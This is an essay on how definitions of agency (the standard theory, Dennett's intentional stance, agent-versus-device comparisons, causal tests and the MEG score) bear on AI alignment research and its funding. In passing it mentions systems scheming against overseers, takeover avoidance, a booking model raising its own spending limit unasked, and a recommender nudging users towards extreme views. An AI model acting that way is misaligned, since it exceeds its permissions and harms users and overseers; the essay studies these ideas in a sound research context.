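# How definitions of agency shape AI alignment research and its funding

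## What agency means and why its definition matters to alignment

Agency is the capacity to act. Philosophers since Aristotle have asked what that capacity consists of, and until recently they asked mostly about humans. Companies now sell language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce more of it, as "agents" that can browse the web, run code and spend a user's money. AI safety researchers disagree about whether the word fits. Their disagreement could affect which research gets done and funded, because a definition of agency may also imply what to fear from an agent, and people who fear different things tend to study different things and seek funding for them.

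Engineers use the word "agent" more loosely than philosophers do. LangChain, which makes software for building AI agents, counts any system in which a language model decides the order of an application's steps. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) cites this as one of several company definitions, and argues that the variety makes research hard to evaluate and may leave policymakers working from obsolete definitions. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) similarly observes that AI researchers set much looser conditions for agency than researchers who study human behaviour do. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, the best known in the field, defines AI as the study of agents. In *Interrogating artificial agency*, Wong (2025) objects that they never defend the premise that artificial systems are agents.

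### Alignment, threat models and research agendas

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines alignment as an AI system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and misalignment as its propensity to use them in ways that conflict with those. The intentions may be those of developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole, and a system can satisfy some of these people while failing others.

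The word "alignment" also covers several distinct goals. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three. Under "task reliability", an aligned system does what its developers want. Under "social judiciousness", it avoids creating or worsening harmful social trends, which a recommendation engine may fail to do even when it works exactly as its designers planned. "Takeover avoidance" concerns future systems powerful enough to pursue unwanted outcomes despite human resistance.

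Some definitions of misalignment depend on a view of what goes on inside a machine. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines misalignment as an AI system "knowingly" causing harm against its developers' intent. Here, "knowingly" means that the system could in principle predict the reason for the harmful output, even if it could not put that reason into words. So if a system tells a joke about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral, this counts as a mistake and not as misalignment.

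A threat model describes what would cause a harm, the steps by which it would happen, and where someone could stop it. A research agenda is a set of questions and methods that a threat model justifies. Changing the threat model can reverse the value of research. Jha and colleagues give the example of work to reduce hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods as fact. A researcher worried about misinformation would see this work as clear progress, but one worried about a capable system scheming against its overseers may not welcome it unless specific countermeasures come with it, because it makes the system more competent.

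Published research agendas also depend on where people think the danger lies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists gaps in managing risks from agents, including how to govern systems that spawn sub-agents and how to assess systems that keep changing themselves after release. Someone who located all the danger in the goals of a single, finished model would have little reason to include either.

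### The standard theory of agency

On the standard philosophical account, agency is the capacity for intentional action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry traces this account to work by Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in the 1950s and 1960s. In the entry's example, you come home and turn on the light, which alerts a burglar you didn't know was there. Turning on the light and alerting the burglar are the same event, and it counts as your action because you intended it under at least one description, turning on the light. A reflex kick when a doctor taps your knee isn't intentional under any description, so it is merely something that happens to you.

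On this view, acting intentionally is closely connected to acting for a reason. In Davidson's early version, a reason consists of a desire for some end and a belief about how to reach it. For example, you flip a switch because you want to see and believe the switch will light the room. Many philosophers now add intentions as a third kind of state. They think no combination of beliefs and desires can replace intentions, partly because people make plans and stick to them over months.

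Davidson also argued that the belief and desire that explain the movement cause it. An intentional action is therefore an event that the right mental states cause in the right way, and an agent is a being whose internal organisation allows such states to cause such events.

The theory's most persistent problem is the phrase "in the right way." Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of a man hanging on his rope, and so intends to loosen his grip. The intention unnerves him so much that his hand slips. He has all the required mental states, and they cause the movement he intended, but he has not acted. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. In other cases too, finding a belief, a desire and a matching movement is not enough to establish action, because the belief and desire must also cause the movement in the right way.

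### Why the theory is hard to apply to machines

Philosophers of action usually assume that a person is an agent and ask which of the person's movements count as actions. Wong points out that with a machine, we must first ask whether it can act at all. On the standard theory, the answer depends on whether the machine has beliefs and desires, and philosophers disagree about what would count as having them. Most defenders of the theory are realists, who require internal states with the right content. Davidson himself thought that only creatures with language could have such states, a condition that once excluded every machine but no longer clearly does.

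Sceptics point out that a language model may give inconsistent answers when a question is reworded, whereas a stable belief should not depend on the wording. List (2026), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, answers this objection with an argument from Levinstein and Herrmann. Developers train these models to predict text, and representing the world accurately inside the model could help with prediction, so belief-like states might arise as a by-product. Whether they do is largely an empirical question. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reaches a bolder conclusion, that language agents can have both beliefs and desires according to a wide range of theories, though perhaps not according to a theory that ties mental states closely to human internal organisation.

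Fluent conversation cannot settle whether a system has agency. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) note that people credited even ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, with understanding, and that a more consistent chatbot might only strengthen the illusion. Some researchers avoid the dispute. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025), for example, treats a system as having agency to the extent that it adapts its actions *as if* it had beliefs and goals.

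Even if belief-like states exist, the theory still requires them to cause the action, and there is experimental evidence on this point. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model, gpt-oss-20b, navigate a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text to fetch a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. They estimated its beliefs with probes, small classifiers that predict the model's position and the state of the key and door from its internal activity. They estimated its desires by working backwards from its moves to the values that would best explain them. The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best available move, given the estimated belief, minus the expected value of the move the model made.

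Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers made the model move before it wrote any reasoning, and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The probes' estimate of the state became less certain over the same interval, so a more certain belief does not explain the improvement. In three failures the team describes, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked, that the way was blocked.

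The inferred values predicted only 45 per cent of unseen moves made after reasoning, compared with 25 per cent for a blind guess among four directions, so the "desires" in the calculation are rough estimates. The model's reports came from separate runs and may not match whatever was active when it moved. Okcu and colleagues also tested causation more directly. When they transplanted reasoning text from a different decision, the move tended to follow the text, but editing the internal activity from which the probes could read the state gave them only limited control over the move. The standard theory requires a belief to drive action, so a state that carries the right information without doing so is not yet a belief in that sense.

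The theory may also be too strict. Bacteria swim toward food, and a jazz player improvises without consulting a plan. Several philosophers hold that some such behaviour is agency without mental representation. If so, a machine without beliefs and desires could still be an agent of a more basic kind. Many defenders of the standard theory can accept this on a modest reading, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which the theory covers one central kind of agency and leaves room for others. Freire and colleagues propose a category of this sort for AI, the "agentic tool", which pursues goals with some autonomy but has no intentions of its own.

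### Other accounts, applied to a travel booking

Levine (2026) remarks in *Math for AI safety* that when an AI system books a wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was *trying* to do. For example, a language model asked to get a user to Lisbon by Tuesday morning might buy a ticket for a flight that lands that evening. On the standard theory, what the model was trying to do depends on its inner states. It may have represented the arrival time incorrectly, or it may have had the right time and bought the ticket anyway. The second possibility is more troubling and gives researchers a reason to look inside the model.

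Other philosophers set inner causes aside and call a system an agent if treating it as having beliefs and desires predicts its behavior well enough. Daniel Dennett named this way of predicting behavior the intentional stance. The booking model qualifies if its owner can predict what it will do when the first website crashes by assuming that it wants a ticket to Lisbon. The risk is that a different aim predicts its behavior better. Wanting any confirmed booking, for example, might fit a month of its purchases more closely than anything its users asked for.

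Researchers have also tried to measure goal-directedness, the degree to which behaviour is organised around bringing about some outcome. They test how much better a supposed goal predicts a system's choices than chance does, so each score applies to a particular goal. A model that tries site after site and date after date would score high for the goal of obtaining a ticket. A model that strongly pursues a goal could also take steps that nobody requested, such as raising its own spending limit.

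On the enactive account, which starts from living things, an agent must produce and maintain itself and act by norms that arise from that need. A bacterium meets these conditions, but the booking program does not, because its survival does not depend on whether the user reaches Lisbon. Anyone who accepts this account will look for danger in the people around the program: the traveller who trusts it as though it cared about her trip, and the company that gave it a payment card.

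Agency might instead belong to a group, a network or a human-machine combination, rather than to any one member. The buyer of the ticket would then be the user, the model, the firm that wrote its instructions and perhaps the airline's pricing software together. Thousands of such programs competing for the same fares could push prices up even if none of them aimed to. Levine makes a similar point about safety. He treats cooperativeness as a property of a whole society of humans and AIs, which no test of a single model could establish.

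A last group of authors breaks agency into separable properties that a system can have in different amounts. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) lists seven: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. Its example is a model that checks film times and reviews and then buys a cinema ticket without further prompting. The travel model likewise plans and decides, but takes its final goal from the user. Under this definition, both the concern and the remedy can be tied to a particular property. A designer could reduce the model's autonomy by requiring approval before each payment, and leave its planning intact.

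### From a definition to a grant

If definitions of agency affect alignment research and its funding, they do so by shaping where researchers look for risk, which determines what research they choose and therefore what gets funded.

An essay by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, whose research group studies AI using the mathematics of cause and effect, illustrates the first two links. They interpret agency as goal-directedness, meaning that a system acts as if it were trying to push the world in some direction. They see the danger in goal-directed systems that could become "capable adversaries" if their goals conflict with human interests. They therefore propose measuring goal-directedness in language models and finding out whether useful systems can be only partly goal-directed. An enactive philosopher who denied that language models have goals of their own would need another reason to fund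 either project.

Each link can fail separately. Changing the definition of agency may not change the risk. The traveller misses her morning session whether or not the model counts as an agent, and an engineer who thinks no machine can be an agent could still use Google DeepMind's test for misalignment unchanged. Different threat models can also call for the same research. Jha and colleagues concede that filtering dangerous or biased material out of training data and having outsiders evaluate models may serve people with quite different fears, although they doubt that such overlap is typical.

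A funder may choose a project because the applicants have a good record or because the work is cheap and likely to finish. Funders also state in their calls for proposals what they will and will not support, which gives researchers who need grants a reason to adopt the funders' vocabulary. So even when the projects a funder supports fit its definition of agency, that is weak evidence that the definition guided its choices.

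## Agency as a useful way to predict behaviour

Suppose you are playing chess against a computer and want to predict its next move. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) distinguished three ways to do this, which he called stances. From the physical stance, you would work out the move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but it involves too many variables for anyone to manage. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, such as when they predict that an unplugged computer will do nothing.

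From the design stance, you ignore what a chess computer is made of and assume that each part does its job. If you know the program, you can predict the next move by following its instructions, provided nothing breaks. By 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict this way. The remaining option is the intentional stance, in which you assume that the computer has the goal of winning and has information about the board, and work out the most rational move given both.

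Treating a system as a rational agent rarely gives one certain prediction. A typical chess position allows many legal moves, but Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, estimates that perhaps half a dozen have any merit, so assuming a chess computer is rational rules out most of the options. The prediction can still fail if you are wrong about the computer's goals or information, or if it plays badly. The design stance has similar limits. You can use it to predict when an alarm clock will ring, but not what the clock will do after someone fills it with liquid helium.

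The same method works on animals. You assume the animal has the beliefs it ought to have, given what it has seen, and the desires it ought to have, given its needs. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, you expect it to go for the cheese. You can predict this without knowing anything about its brain.

### From useful prediction to real belief

Many people would accept this as a convenient way of talking, but Dennett goes further. He holds that a system is a believer in the full sense if the intentional stance reliably predicts a large amount of its behaviour, and that having beliefs is nothing more than this.

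For Dennett, a thing qualifies only if treating it as a rational agent helps us predict what it will do. A lectern fails this test. We could explain why it stays where it is by saying that it wants to be at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there. But this gives us no predictive power, because we already knew that the lectern would do nothing and made up a belief and a desire to match.

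Dennett counts even a thermostat as a believer, though a minimal one. We can say that it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer. But if someone wired the same device to a water tank, we would have to say that its states were about the water level. If an engineer gave it a camera to spot shivering occupants, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy its own fuel, it would be much harder to move to another job, and so it would be more reasonable to say that its beliefs were about heat. Dennett thinks no single addition marks the point where real belief begins.

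Jonathan Bennett, another philosopher, wanted a stricter test. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he proposes that explaining behaviour by wants is justified when it groups together behaviours that no single mechanism accounts for. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different sights and smells, and probably no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. A simple thermostat seems to fail this test, because one switching mechanism accounts for everything it does.

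Dennett also denies that beliefs exist only for observers who are bad at physics. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. They would still miss something if they didn't see that he could have placed the same order with countless other movements, or that another broker could have placed it, with the same effect on the market. We are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it works is a matter of fact.

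In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) made this idea more precise. Sending a picture of 900 black and white dots one dot at a time takes 900 bits. If the picture shows five black bars with a few stray dots, you can use fewer bits by sending a rule for the bars and a list of exceptions. On Dennett's definition, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody has found that description.

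Dennett's larger example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to one simple rule. Mathematicians have shown that these cells can form a general-purpose computer, which could run a chess program. To predict White's next move, an observer who knew only the rule would have to follow a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, while one who recognised a chess player could look for a good move. Dennett holds that beliefs and desires are real because attributing them makes prediction easier in this way.

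### Comparing agents with devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn the choice of stance into a calculation. They set aside the design stance and compare two kinds of description. A "device" description gives a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An "agent" description gives a goal, and the observer works out what a system with that goal would do.

Either a mechanical description or a description in terms of goals can be the simpler one. Newton's laws predict the curve of a falling stone more easily than a desire to reach the ground does. For a neural network that plays the board game Go, a mechanical description is an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

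Let *M*<sub>d</sub> be the probability that the device hypothesis gives to the behaviour we observed, and let *M*<sub>g</sub> be the probability that the agent hypothesis gives to it. Each is a weighted average, *M*<sub>d</sub> over many possible devices and *M*<sub>g</sub> over many possible goals. If we start out thinking that agent and device are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

P(agent | behaviour) = *M*<sub>g</sub> / (*M*<sub>g</sub> + *M*<sub>d</sub>)

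The team tried this on a triangle they steered around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its own last move and the kind of cell in front of it. That gives 24 situations with four possible responses to each, so there are roughly 10<sup>14</sup> possible devices. An agent's goal was one of the four balloons, and it usually took an optimal step towards it, with an unknown error rate.

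In one run the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon. This exact series of moves had a probability of about 13 in a billion under the device hypothesis and about 12 in a million under the agent hypothesis. Both numbers are tiny because any particular series of moves is unlikely, but only their ratio matters. The moves were about 940 times more probable under the agent hypothesis, which raises the probability that the triangle is an agent from 50 per cent to 99.9 per cent.

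The table shows four of the runs. The scores are the negative natural logarithms of the two probabilities, so lower is better, and a one-point difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 99.9% |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | above 99.9% |
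| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | below 1 in 200 million |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 8% |

The inefficient route still counts as agency, because the balloon was hard to reach and a simple reactive rule would probably not have reached it. The random run shows a weakness of the method. Neither hypothesis explains random movement well, but the formula allows only two answers, so "device" gets 92 per cent.

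The result also depends on which kinds of agent the observer considers. In another run, the triangle changed its target partway through. The hypothesis of an agent with one fixed goal scored 92.14, much worse than the device hypothesis at 64.49. When the team allowed for occasional changes of goal, the agent hypothesis scored 30.30, better than the device hypothesis.

Weighing simplicity poses a deeper problem. The general version of the theory gives shorter descriptions more weight. But a device's rule can itself contain a planning program, so an observer can redescribe any agent as a device by adding a fixed length to the description, and the agent hypothesis can never lead by more than that addition allows. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising computing time as well, which would count heavily against this redescription. The agent hypothesis would then face no penalty for its planning,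 and everything may look like an agent, so they propose a penalty on goals to compensate. The observer chooses all of these settings. The observer also decides what counts as the system and what counts as its inputs and outputs, which is part of what other researchers call a reference frame.

### One system, many interpretations

Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl and colleagues have developed a research programme on "as-if agency". They ask what it would take to interpret a system consistently as an agent. They expect most systems to allow many such interpretations, and they don't look for a single correct one.

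In their earlier work, an interpretation assigns beliefs about the outside world to each internal state of a system. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input moves the system from one state to another, the new state's beliefs are the ones Bayes' rule would produce from the old beliefs and the input. More than one interpretation can be consistent, much as the states of Dennett's thermostat could be about a room or a tank.

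McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, consider only a system's inputs and outputs, not its internal states. They pair a system with an environment and a condition for success, and call the system optimal if no other system would have a better chance of succeeding at least once. They prove that a system is deterministic, meaning that it never acts at random, if and only if there is some environment and condition for success for which it is the *only* optimal system.

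A system can be the only best one for some task if and only if it is deterministic. If a system picks at random between two moves and still does as well as possible, always making one of those moves would do just as well, so the random system can't be the only best one. In the other direction, the rough idea is that for any deterministic system, we can invent a task that rewards exactly what it does. Dennett jokingly did this with a lectern, which he described as wanting to stay where it was.

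The result changes for systems with limited abilities. Suppose a driver must take the second exit but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns off, he takes the wrong exit, and if he never does, he misses both. The best driver with no memory turns off at random. McGregor and colleagues use a case of this kind to show that random behaviour can be uniquely optimal when we compare a system only with others that share its limits.

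Every deterministic system fits at least one goal perfectly, so a perfect fit between a system's behaviour and some goal is not evidence of agency. McGregor and colleagues think their work casts doubt on whether we can separate agents from non-agents in the way Orseau and colleagues try to. This doubt is only partly justified, because Orseau and colleagues ask whether a *simple* goal explains the behaviour better than a simple mechanism does, and the theorem doesn't settle that question. But it does mean that the answer depends heavily on how the observer measures simplicity.

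Dennett accepts that rival interpretations can conflict. He imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who each have a theory of what a woman named Ella believes and wants. Both could get rich by betting on her behaviour, and each dismisses occasional wrong predictions as noise. Yet they might disagree even about whether she will take her own life. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which theory describes her real beliefs. This is a problem for anyone deciding whether to trust a powerful AI system, because two theories with equally good records could disagree about the most important case.

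### Ngo's objection: we don't know which goals to assume

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argues that the intentional stance is least useful for the systems we most need to understand. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The assumption that a system is rational predicts nothing until we add what the system wants.
2. The stance works on familiar systems because we already know which goals they are likely to have.
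3. We lack this knowledge about a new neural network with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Whether our ideas about human goals apply to it is the very thing we need a theory of agency to tell us.
4. So the stance can't tell us how such a network will behave.

Dennett would grant the first premise, since he wrote in 1971 that a chess player may be unable to predict a computer without knowing its goals and information. The third premise is more open to dispute, and the same paper contains material for a reply. Dennett imagines us landing on a distant planet full of creatures quite unlike us. If natural selection produced them, we can study the dangers and resources around them, work out which goals would help them survive and reproduce, and start predicting their behaviour. Training also selects for some behaviours over others, so the tasks on which developers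 trained a network could give us a first guess at its goals.

Knowing what developers rewarded gives only a first guess at what a network wants, and it doesn't settle whether the network wants anything. Ngo distinguishes between the objective a system was selected to achieve and any goal the system itself has. Insects help to run complex societies without understanding them, and a program could trade shares very well without aiming to become powerful.

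A different reply is to infer the goals from behaviour, as Orseau and colleagues do with inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from actions to goals. Their program only had to choose among four balloons as possible goals, so a triangle trying to stay as far as possible from every balloon would have matched none of them. They also describe a version that considers every goal a computer could represent, but nobody could run it in full. Behaviour can therefore narrow down the goals if we start with a reasonable list, and Ngo's question becomes how to write that list for a system unlike any we have known.

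Ngo adds that a system can try to achieve something without taking the best available actions, and that we must look at how such a system thinks to find its goals. The second claim seems too strong. Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers his estimate as mistakes appear, and Orseau and colleagues recognised the triangle's aim even though its route was nearly twice as long as necessary. However, their model treats errors as random. If a system makes the same mistake every time, its behaviour may look just like the skilled pursuit of another goal, and evidence about its internal workings would then help.

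### Shah's objection: prediction is not explanation

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a separate objection in a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay by the pseudonymous jbkjr (2021). He agrees that Dennett describes the human concept of agency well, but denies that this concept can support an argument that AI is dangerous.

Shah starts from the claim that an AI system will do something new after its release, and that this will lead to human extinction. The usual explanation is that the system is an agent with the wrong goal. On Dennett's account, this means that the intentional stance reliably predicts what the system does. But our evidence for that comes from situations we have already seen, none of which involved human extinction, so we have no reason to expect the same predictions to hold in a situation that does. Shah concludes that the case for danger has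 to rest on something else, such as how the system works inside, trends across many systems, or the kinds of solution that a training method tends to favour.

In reply, jbkjr suggested that we could also require an intentional description to predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Building one would require some knowledge of how the system works, but this would add to Dennett's definition, not replace it. Shah agreed. They ended up using the stance to define "agent" and some further theory to predict when the pattern will continue.

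Dennett gives two answers to why the intentional stance works on people. The first is that evolution designed us to believe and want roughly what we should. The second, which he thought we still lacked, would describe how the machinery in our brains produces this result. For an AI system, the first answer would appeal to training instead of evolution. That gives us some confidence in predicting its behaviour in situations like those in training, but much less in others. Similarly, in Dennett's example, knowing what an alarm clock is designed to do doesn't help predict its behaviour when it is full of liquid helium.

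List treats the success of intentional explanations as evidence of agency, and thinks Dennett was wrong to *define* agency by that success. A driving licence, for example, is evidence that someone can drive, but it isn't the ability itself. Physicists believe in gravity because they can't explain the motion of bodies well without it. Similarly, List argues that if we can't explain an AI system's behaviour well without mentioning its goals, we have good evidence that it really is an agent.

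An AI system can run algorithms and still have goals, just as a human being is both a biological system and an agent. Running algorithms therefore doesn't show that the system only behaves *as if* it had goals, as some people say. List asks at which level of description we find the states that control an action. A goal controls an action if the system would not have acted without that goal, and would still have acted with it in similar circumstances.

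If List is right, agency is a real property that can cause behaviour, and "because it is an agent" becomes a proper explanation. That answers only part of Shah's objection, because List's test covers *similar* circumstances and Shah is worried about very different ones. The comparison with gravity is also too favourable to agency, since physicists have a law for how gravity acts in places they have never visited, and there is no comparable law for how a network's goals will carry over to a new setting. Even if we need *some* intentional explanation, we still have to work out which of several goals is the right one.

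### Research that follows from this account

Someone who accepts Dennett's account will mainly want to study what AI systems do. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* recommends that researchers ask how much sense it makes to treat a system as an agent, given what they know, instead of debating whether it is one. To answer that, they need to test the system in many settings, because a goal that predicts its behaviour in only one of them saves little effort.

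*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* likewise measures agency by how robustly a system adapts to achieve coherent goals across a range of general environments. Programs that play only chess or Go may do this within their game but not elsewhere. Language models work in many settings but are sensitive to wording, so evaluators could reword a request and check whether the same goal still predicts the model's choices.

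The other main task is to infer goals from behaviour, and here the design of the test matters more than the amount of data. In the run where the triangle changed its target, its moves for a stretch had ruled out one balloon but did not yet show which of the others it was heading for. More steps along the shared path would not have helped. The observer learned the target only after the triangle entered a corridor that led to only one balloon.

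Evaluators can deliberately set up choices in which the candidate goals favour different options. To learn whether the travel-booking model's goal is a timely arrival or just any confirmed booking, they can offer it a choice between a confirmed ticket that would get the traveller there too late and a waiting-list place on a flight that would arrive in time. They can then repeat the choice with different prices, cities and instructions. To compare the results, they need a score for how well each candidate goal predicts the model's choices, which maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) provides.

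## Measuring how far a system pursues a goal

To score how strongly a system pursues a goal, researchers first have to distinguish pursuing an outcome from causing it by accident. A rock that happens to block a pipe stops the water, but it isn't trying to. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues distinguish the two by asking what the system would do if the world worked differently.

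### Agents as systems that adapt

Kenton and colleagues define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if someone fitted a wider pipe. They object that Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices could wrongly count the rock as an agent, because the comparison uses only what a system actually does.

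The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can try to go left or right, but the floor is icy and the mouse slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is in the right-hand square nine times out of ten, and otherwise in the left-hand one. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it tries to go left.

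Suppose an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse switches to going left, it has adapted to a change in what its actions achieve. It should also switch if the cheese stays on the right but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose.

Further experiments can show which outcome the mouse wants for its own sake. The experimenter could give the mouse cheese wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. The experimenter could also make the mouse's choice have no effect on anything. A system that still adjusted its behaviour would not be doing so to bring about a result.

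Kenton and colleagues prove that experiments like these would correctly identify every decision and every goal, given some strong assumptions. For example, every agent must act optimally in every situation, and the experimenter must be able to change how each part of the world works and tell the agents about the changes.

An ordinary thermostat is not an agent under this definition. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn it on whenever the room got cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent. The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding some of its actions. Training in a different environment would have led to different behaviour, so the training process counts as an agent. The finished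 system usually doesn't, because it stops learning when training ends.

Language models are a harder case. Developers normally freeze their parameters before release too, but MacDermott and colleagues point out in their essay on agency that people can teach a language model things in the prompt. If you tell the travel-booking model that an airline's website has swapped its "confirm" and "cancel" buttons, and it then presses the right one, it has adapted without retraining.

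Whether a system is judged safe can depend on the definition. A system that recommends content may do better by pushing its users towards extreme views, because those views make their clicks easier to predict. Tom Everitt and others had proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, rather than for real clicks. They argued that the system would then have no incentive to change anyone's mind.

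Kenton and colleagues, who include Everitt, found a gap in this argument. Developers commonly build such user models from records of past clicks, which already reflect how people's opinions shift when they see recommended content. If people reacted to the content differently, the records would change, which would change the user model and then the recommendations. The system's policy therefore adapts to its own influence on people, and Kenton and colleagues interpret this influence as goal-directed.

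The choice of boundary can also hide a goal. Some reinforcement learning systems combine a "critic", which predicts the reward for each action, with an "actor", which uses those predictions to choose actions. An analyst who treated only the critic as an agent would conclude that the system wasn't trying to influence its reward, because the critic aims only to predict accurately. The experiments would identify both components as agents, and an analyst who treated the pair as one system would find that it does try to influence the reward.

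The definition has drawbacks as a measure, since it gives only a yes or no answer and an observer must first decide which variables describe how the world works and which describe what happens in it. In a comment under zac_kenton's announcement of the work on the Alignment Forum, Everitt wrote that the definition's primary value was conceptual clarification, and that it hardly mattered whether practical algorithms existed.

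### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaced the yes-or-no answer to whether a system pursues a goal with a score. The score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), quantifies Dennett's idea that we may attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

Their mouse doesn't slip. It sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right, which are equally likely, and moves either towards it or away from it. Suppose it goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time. To calculate its score, we first write the goal as a utility function, which here gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

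Next we need to know how a mouse with this goal would behave. A perfect mouse would always get the cheese, but a clumsy one can pursue it too. So for every possible level of success, we take the policy that is as random as it can be while still reaching that level. Entropy is a measure of randomness, and taking the policy with the most entropy means assuming nothing about the mouse except its goal and how well it does. For a single choice like this one, these policies all have the same form:

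P(towards the cheese) = e<sup>β</sup> / (e<sup>β</sup> + e<sup>−β</sup>)

The number β stands for how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. When β is zero, the mouse chooses at random. As β grows, the mouse goes to the cheese more often, and if β is negative, the mouse tends to avoid the cheese.

We then pick the β that best predicts the mouse we observed. The formula gives 80 per cent when β is ln 2, or about 0.69. To see how good this prediction is, we take the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did:

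0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

Values closer to zero indicate better predictions. Someone who knew nothing about the mouse would give each direction a probability of one half and score ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. MEG is the improvement over this guess, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best prediction gives that direction a probability of one, whose logarithm is zero, so MEG is 0.69.

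| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

For a policy π that makes several decisions, the general formula is:

MEG<sub>U</sub>(π) = max<sub>π′</sub> E<sub>π</sub>[ Σ<sub>D</sub> ( ln π′(D) − ln(1/*n*<sub>D</sub>) ) ]

Here π′ ranges over the maximum entropy policies for the utility function U, and π′(D) is the probability that π′ gives to the choice made at decision D, given what the system observes. Decision D has *n*<sub>D</sub> options, and E<sub>π</sub> is an average over what happens when the system follows π.

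We can read the score as the weight of evidence that the system is pursuing the goal rather than choosing at random. Each move by the perfect mouse is twice as likely if it is pursuing the goal, so ten moves favour that hypothesis by about a thousand to one. Ten typical moves by the 80 per cent mouse favour it by only about seven to one. A system that makes more decisions, or has more options each time, can reach a higher score, so raw scores from tasks of different sizes aren't comparable.

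### How the score behaves

The units of utility are arbitrary, so a good measure shouldn't depend on them. If we fixed β at 1 and used the utilities directly, the average log-probability for the perfect mouse would be −0.13. Doubling all the utilities would raise it to −0.018, as if the mouse wanted the cheese more. MEG avoids this by choosing the best β for each set of utilities, so doubling the utilities halves β and leaves the predictions unchanged.

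Multiplying the utilities by a negative number also leaves the score unchanged, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always gets it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that perfect avoidance is just as unlikely to be an accident. They mention that one could add a minus sign for systems that do worse than chance. A safety evaluator would probably want that sign, since otherwise a model that reliably deletes a user's files would get the same score as one that reliably protects them.

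MEG is zero for any outcome that the system's choices can't affect. No mouse can have a positive score for pursuing tomorrow's weather.

If we don't know the goal, we can calculate the score for many candidate utility functions and take the highest. In the cheese example, there are effectively only three candidates: wanting it, wanting to avoid it, and not caring. In more complicated settings, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust it step by step. This search may miss the best candidate, so it gives a lower bound on the highest score.

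They also prove a theorem about means and ends. Suppose the travel model can affect when the traveller arrives only through the booking record. If we consider every possible utility function over each, the model must score at least as high for the booking record as for the arrival. Evaluators can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting for the outcome. But the score alone doesn't show whether the model pursues the booking for its own sake. To find out, evaluators would need an experiment like the one in which cheese no longer depends on the mouse's position.

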